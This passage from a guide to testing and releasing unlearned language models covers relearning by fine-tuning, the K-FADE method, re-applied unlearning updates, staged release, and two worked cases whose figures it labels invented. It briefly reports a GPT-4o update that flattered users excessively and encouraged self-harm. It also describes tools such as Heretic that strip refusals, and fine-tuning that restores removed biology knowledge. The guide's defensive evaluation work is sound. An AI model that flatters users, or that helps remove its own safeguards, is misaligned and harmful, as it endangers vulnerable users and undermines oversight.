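Casper and colleagues, writing in March 2026, knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Thinking Machines Lab provided another example in July with Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to draw out the model's worst-case capabilities. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add materially to the risk open models already posed. It also considered whether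 Inkling's handling of images and sound, or its ease of customisation, would make harmful abilities easier to use, because it did not think being less dangerous than the most dangerous models was enough.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions variants with their refusals suppressed but gives no scores for them, so readers can't check the conclusion it reports. Neither company needed a reference model, because neither claimed to have unlearned anything, but the company in case A needs one.

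### Models that users can only prompt

A developer can let users prompt an unlearned model if it meets the pass mark in the prompt and sampling tests at the most permissive settings users can choose. The developer should also use filters, because unlearning doesn't protect against material that users paste into the prompt. The developer should run the tests with the filters off and then on. If the model passes only with them on, the developer should credit the filters in its public claim.

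Monitoring is a third layer. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic detected people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used what it found to strengthen its safeguards. A company can detect and respond to misuse this way only while the model runs on its own servers.

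Theft of the weights or the release of a similar model can weaken this arrangement. If a model passes prompt tests but fails a relearning test, its theft would be as dangerous as its release, so the developer has to protect the weights accordingly. The developer should also be careful about publishing a model closely related to the hosted one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

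### Models that customers can fine-tune

A fine-tuning service gives customers a way to undo unlearning, but it also lets the provider change each model again before the customer uses it. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, studied how to take advantage of this. Their method, K-FADE, replaces the many small steps of gradient ascent with a few carefully chosen ones:

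$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\eta\,(G_\theta+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

The gradient ∇*L* points in the direction that most increases the model's loss on the forget set, and η sets the size of the step. The matrix *G*_θ estimates how strongly each change to the weights would alter the model's output on the retain set. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the step in directions that would alter that output more. If two directions help forgetting equally but one alters the retain-set output a hundred times as strongly, the step in that direction is about a hundred times smaller. The small number λ keeps the calculation stable.

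For a model with billions of weights, the full matrix would be far too large to store, so K-FADE approximates it layer by layer with pairs of much smaller matrices.

McKinney and colleagues tested the method on Zephyr-7B. It lowered the score on WMDP's biology questions from 64.3% to 30.1%, about as far as RMU did, and the general knowledge score fell by about one point. It also changed the model's answers to ordinary instructions less than RMU did, with an average divergence from the original model of 0.029 per token versus 0.053.

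Fine-tuning for 200 steps restored nearly all of the biology score in models unlearned with K-FADE, RMU and a third method, ELM. The fine-tuning data was Wikipedia text, harmless biology papers or a small part of the forget set. K-FADE was the most resistant to fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, but fine-tuning on the biology papers reversed its unlearning.

The provider can respond by re-applying the change that unlearning made:

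$$\theta_{\text{served}}=\theta_{\text{customer}}+(\theta_{\text{unlearned}}-\theta_{\text{base}})$$

Suppose a weight was 0.50 in the base model and 0.47 after unlearning, and is 0.52 in a customer's fine-tuned model. The provider adds the unlearning change of −0.03, without training, and serves the model with 0.49. In the WMDP experiment, K-FADE altered only parts of four layers, about 6% or 7% of the weights, so the stored update is fairly small.

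Re-applying the update lowered the biology score again, even in models fine-tuned directly on the forget set, and it worked better with K-FADE than with RMU or ELM. But McKinney and colleagues report that it restores only some of the unlearning. They also did not design their fine-tuning to resist the update, so a customer who expects the update might resist it better.

A provider that relies on this method should therefore test each customer's model on the held-out questions after re-applying the update, and check that the model can still do the customer's task. It should repeat both checks whenever the customer trains the model further, and shouldn't serve a model that fails. The customer must never receive the weights, because another round of fine-tuning would undo the removal again. These conditions are inferred from the experiment.

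Re-applied unlearning is unsuitable for Ms Varga's data. Anyone who has the unlearned model and the stored update can subtract the update from the model to recover the base model, so keeping the update amounts to keeping the base model. McKinney and colleagues also offer no formal guarantee of removal and say that their setting does not cover people who withdraw their data.

### Open weights and staged release

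In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after finding that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it couldn't stop people from using or sharing a copy they had already downloaded.

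Modified copies also appear quickly. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) describes Heretic, a free tool that removes a model's refusals. Its creator said people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times, and that he had removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Removing refusals is easier than recovering well-removed knowledge, but a relearned copy could spread in the same way.

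A developer releasing open weights should treat an unclear test result as a failure, because it will have no remedy if it later finds an attack that works. The developer of a hosted model can still fix it after release.

Staged release lets a developer learn more about a model before publishing its weights, which can't be undone. The developer might first give the model to vetted testers, then offer monitored prompting, then fine-tuning on its own servers, and publish the weights last. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese developer Z.AI, cite the company's GLM-5.3 as an example. Security partners examined that model in controlled settings before wider access began, and Z.AI published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

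The fine-tuning stage is the most informative about relearning because it shows how real customers' data affects the removal. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using this stage as a rehearsal will usually not want to restrict the training data, since restrictions would hide the misuse the developer is trying to observe. The developer can still withhold or delete a customer's model if the removed knowledge returns.

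Staged release has limits because an attacker can wait for the weights, and a hosted service never exposes a model to attacks that edit its weights directly. Each stage should therefore have its own pass mark, and a few months without incident on a hosted service can't replace a relearning test at the full budget.

Tse and colleagues divide release decisions into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously modified versions, and the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. An unlearned model that passes only while its weights are private belongs in the yellow zone.

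### Upkeep after release

Later updates can undo a removal, but a full sweep after every change would be excessive. For routine updates, the developer can rerun the strongest attack it has found on the new version, the base model and the reference model, with five random seeds each. By the earlier estimate, these 15 runs of 10,000 steps would cost less than $300 for a model of about 7 billion parameters. The developer should repeat the full sweep for major versions and when researchers publish a substantially better attack. It should also use new held-out questions from time to time, because a team that sees the same questions after every update will gradually tune its model to them.

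Merging needs a separate check. Developers often combine two fine-tuned versions of a model by averaging their weights. If only one of them has gone through unlearning, the average contains half of the unlearning change:

$$\tfrac12\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\tfrac12\,\theta_{\text{other}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+\tfrac12(\theta_{\text{unlearned}}-\theta_{\text{base}})+\tfrac12(\theta_{\text{other}}-\theta_{\text{base}})$$

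If merging halves the weight change made by unlearning, the remaining change may not be enough to keep the knowledge suppressed. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without hurting its performance on tasks, so ordinary quality checks won't reveal the problem. Casper and colleagues note that nobody has yet studied merging and compression as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant models. Until someone does, developers should test every merged or compressed copy as a new version.

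Deletion requests keep arriving, and each approximate removal may disturb earlier ones, so the developer should retest the facts from previous requests after every removal. With K-FADE, a provider can calculate the curvature matrix once and handle later requests very quickly. But in an experiment on *TOFU*, fitting the most accurate version of that matrix took about as long as repeating the fine-tuning, so using K-FADE for the first request saved no time. The matrix also becomes less accurate as the model's weights change.

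The company in case B can instead collect a month's requests and retrain once, as the CNIL allows. Computing for twenty requests would then cost about $30 per training pass instead of $600. If requests arrive just after a retraining run, the company may need to do the next run early to meet the legal deadline.

Each old version of the model should have a deletion date and someone responsible for it. A company can delete old versions from its own servers once it has checked that nobody still uses them. If it has to keep one for an audit, it should store it apart from the new version and restrict access. If it released the weights openly, it can remove its own downloads and ask hosting platforms to remove copies. Researchers can sometimes infer from a model's weights which model it descends from, which helps to find altered copies under other names, but the developer can't recall those copies.

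Sooner or later, someone may report that they have recovered the removed knowledge. The following response is an inference from the tests described earlier:

1. Thank the person, ask for the settings and training data, and keep hazardous details off public channels.
2. Compare hashes, to check that the report concerns a version the company released.
3. Repeat the attack on the reference model, to see whether it recovered the knowledge or taught it. Even if it only taught it, the score may still be too dangerous.
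4. For a hosted model, suspend the affected route, such as fine-tuning, or return to an earlier version that resists the attack and does not contain anyone's deleted data.
5. For open weights, stop offering the model, alert the platforms and companies known to use it, and withdraw the claim.
6. Add the attack to the standard test, and publish what happened.

Tse and colleagues say that if a published model turns out to pose an unacceptable risk, the response has to shift to the wider ecosystem, because nobody can reverse the release. For virology, that could mean warning the public bodies and suppliers that guard against biological misuse. The company should identify these contacts before it publishes a model.

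### The decision in case A

Suppose the company could not afford to filter its data and retrain, so it used MLP Breaking with both CIR and minor components. It fixed its pass mark in advance: a recovery fraction of at most 10% against an attacker with $50,000. A second team spent the full budget and got these invented results on the 400 held-out questions:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After the strongest attack |
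|---|---|---|
| Base model | 61% | 62% |
| Unlearned model | 29% | 49% |
| Stand-in reference model | 28% | 37% |
| Best public model of similar size | 58% | 60% |

Scores in general biology and medicine fell by 1.4 points, which is within the promised limit of two points. But the recovery fraction is 12/25, or 48%, and *G* is 9.5 points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 16, so the model fails.

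The stand-in probably makes this result look somewhat worse than it is. If the true reference had scored 42%, the recovery fraction would be 35%, and *G* would fall to 5 points with an interval that includes zero. That result would be too unclear to justify a release that nobody can undo.

An attacker can already download a model that scores 60%, so the company might have published its own model if the pass mark had been based on added risk. But it chose a different pass mark, and changing it after seeing the results would make the test worthless. If the company now thinks the public model makes its precautions pointless, it should say so openly and drop the claim of removal.

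The company should keep the weights private. In the prompt tests, the unlearned model's best score was 31% and the reference model's was 29%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The company can therefore offer the model on its own servers with filters and monitoring, and limit its claims about the removal to prompting. It should not offer fine-tuning until it has tested whether a re-applied update holds.

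To publish a model later, the developer should filter the virology out of the training data, retrain, and test again with more questions. The 400 questions were enough to show that this model failed, but too few to show that even a perfect one passed, because the interval for *G* would still have reached almost four points above zero if the unlearned and reference models had scored equally. About 1,450 questions would be enough under the assumptions made earlier.

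### The decision in case B

The company searched its training data for Ms Varga's details and found her address in another client's ticket, as well as two training examples that the old assistant had written from her conversations. It removed them and retrained from the checkpoint saved before training on her records.

In the first test, again with invented results, the new assistant gave her phone number in 41 of 1,000 replies with document search on and in none with it off. The number was in the search index, so the company deleted the entry and repeated the test. The number then appeared in no replies, with search on or off. It also didn't appear after the company fine-tuned a copy of the assistant on 50,000 examples through its own service.

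The assistant named her illness in 31 of 1,000 replies about her and in 28 of 1,000 replies about invented clients of the same age and district. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the assistant is guessing. The membership test gave an AUC of 0.53, but it adds little evidence because it covered only 60 conversations.

The company should replace the old assistant immediately. It can't yet send Ms Varga the reply saying it has deleted every earlier version, because 40 customers had fine-tuned the old assistant. The company has rebuilt 37 of their models on the new assistant, but the other three customers no longer have their training data. It should give those three a few days to switch to the new assistant, and then it should delete their old models, well before the deadline for replying. If it can't finish in time, it has to tell her that some copies remain and when it will delete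 them.

### What the public report should disclose

METR's review of gpt-oss is a good example of openness about test conditions. METR disclosed that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement, that OpenAI had to approve its report, and that it had removed a passage at OpenAI's request. The list below is inferred from weaknesses in published tests and should fit on one page when filled in.

- **Claim:** what is gone, for whom and at what attack budget, and what the claim leaves out, such as text supplied in a prompt.
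- **Version:** the date and the hash of every released file, including compressed ones. For a hosted model, the filters and settings in use.
- **Method:** how the developer removed the knowledge, and whether it retrained, filtered or edited existing weights.
- **Pass mark:** the limit, the date on which the developer fixed it, the reason for it and any later change.
- **Questions:** how many held-out facts the test used, how the developer chose them and in what formats it asked them.
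- **Comparison models:** what the reference model was, and how any stand-in differs from a true one.
- **Attacks:** the kinds of data, the number of settings tried, the steps, GPU-hours and cost of the strongest run, and whether recovery was still rising when it ended.
- **Results:** the scores of the base, reference and unlearned models before and after the strongest attack, with the recovery fraction and margins of error.
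- **Other routes:** results for prompts, repeated sampling, compression and merging, or a statement that nobody tested them.
- **Side effects:** what the model lost in related subjects and in general ability.
- **Outside checks:** who repeated the test, what access they had, who paid them, what they could not publish and which of their recommendations the developer rejected.
- **Upkeep:** what triggers a new test, the date of the last one, where to report a recovery and what the developer will do about it.

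The report should leave out hazardous test material. For personal data, it should describe the procedure and the results on invented clients. It should not name the person who asked for deletion or reveal that the company ever held her records.
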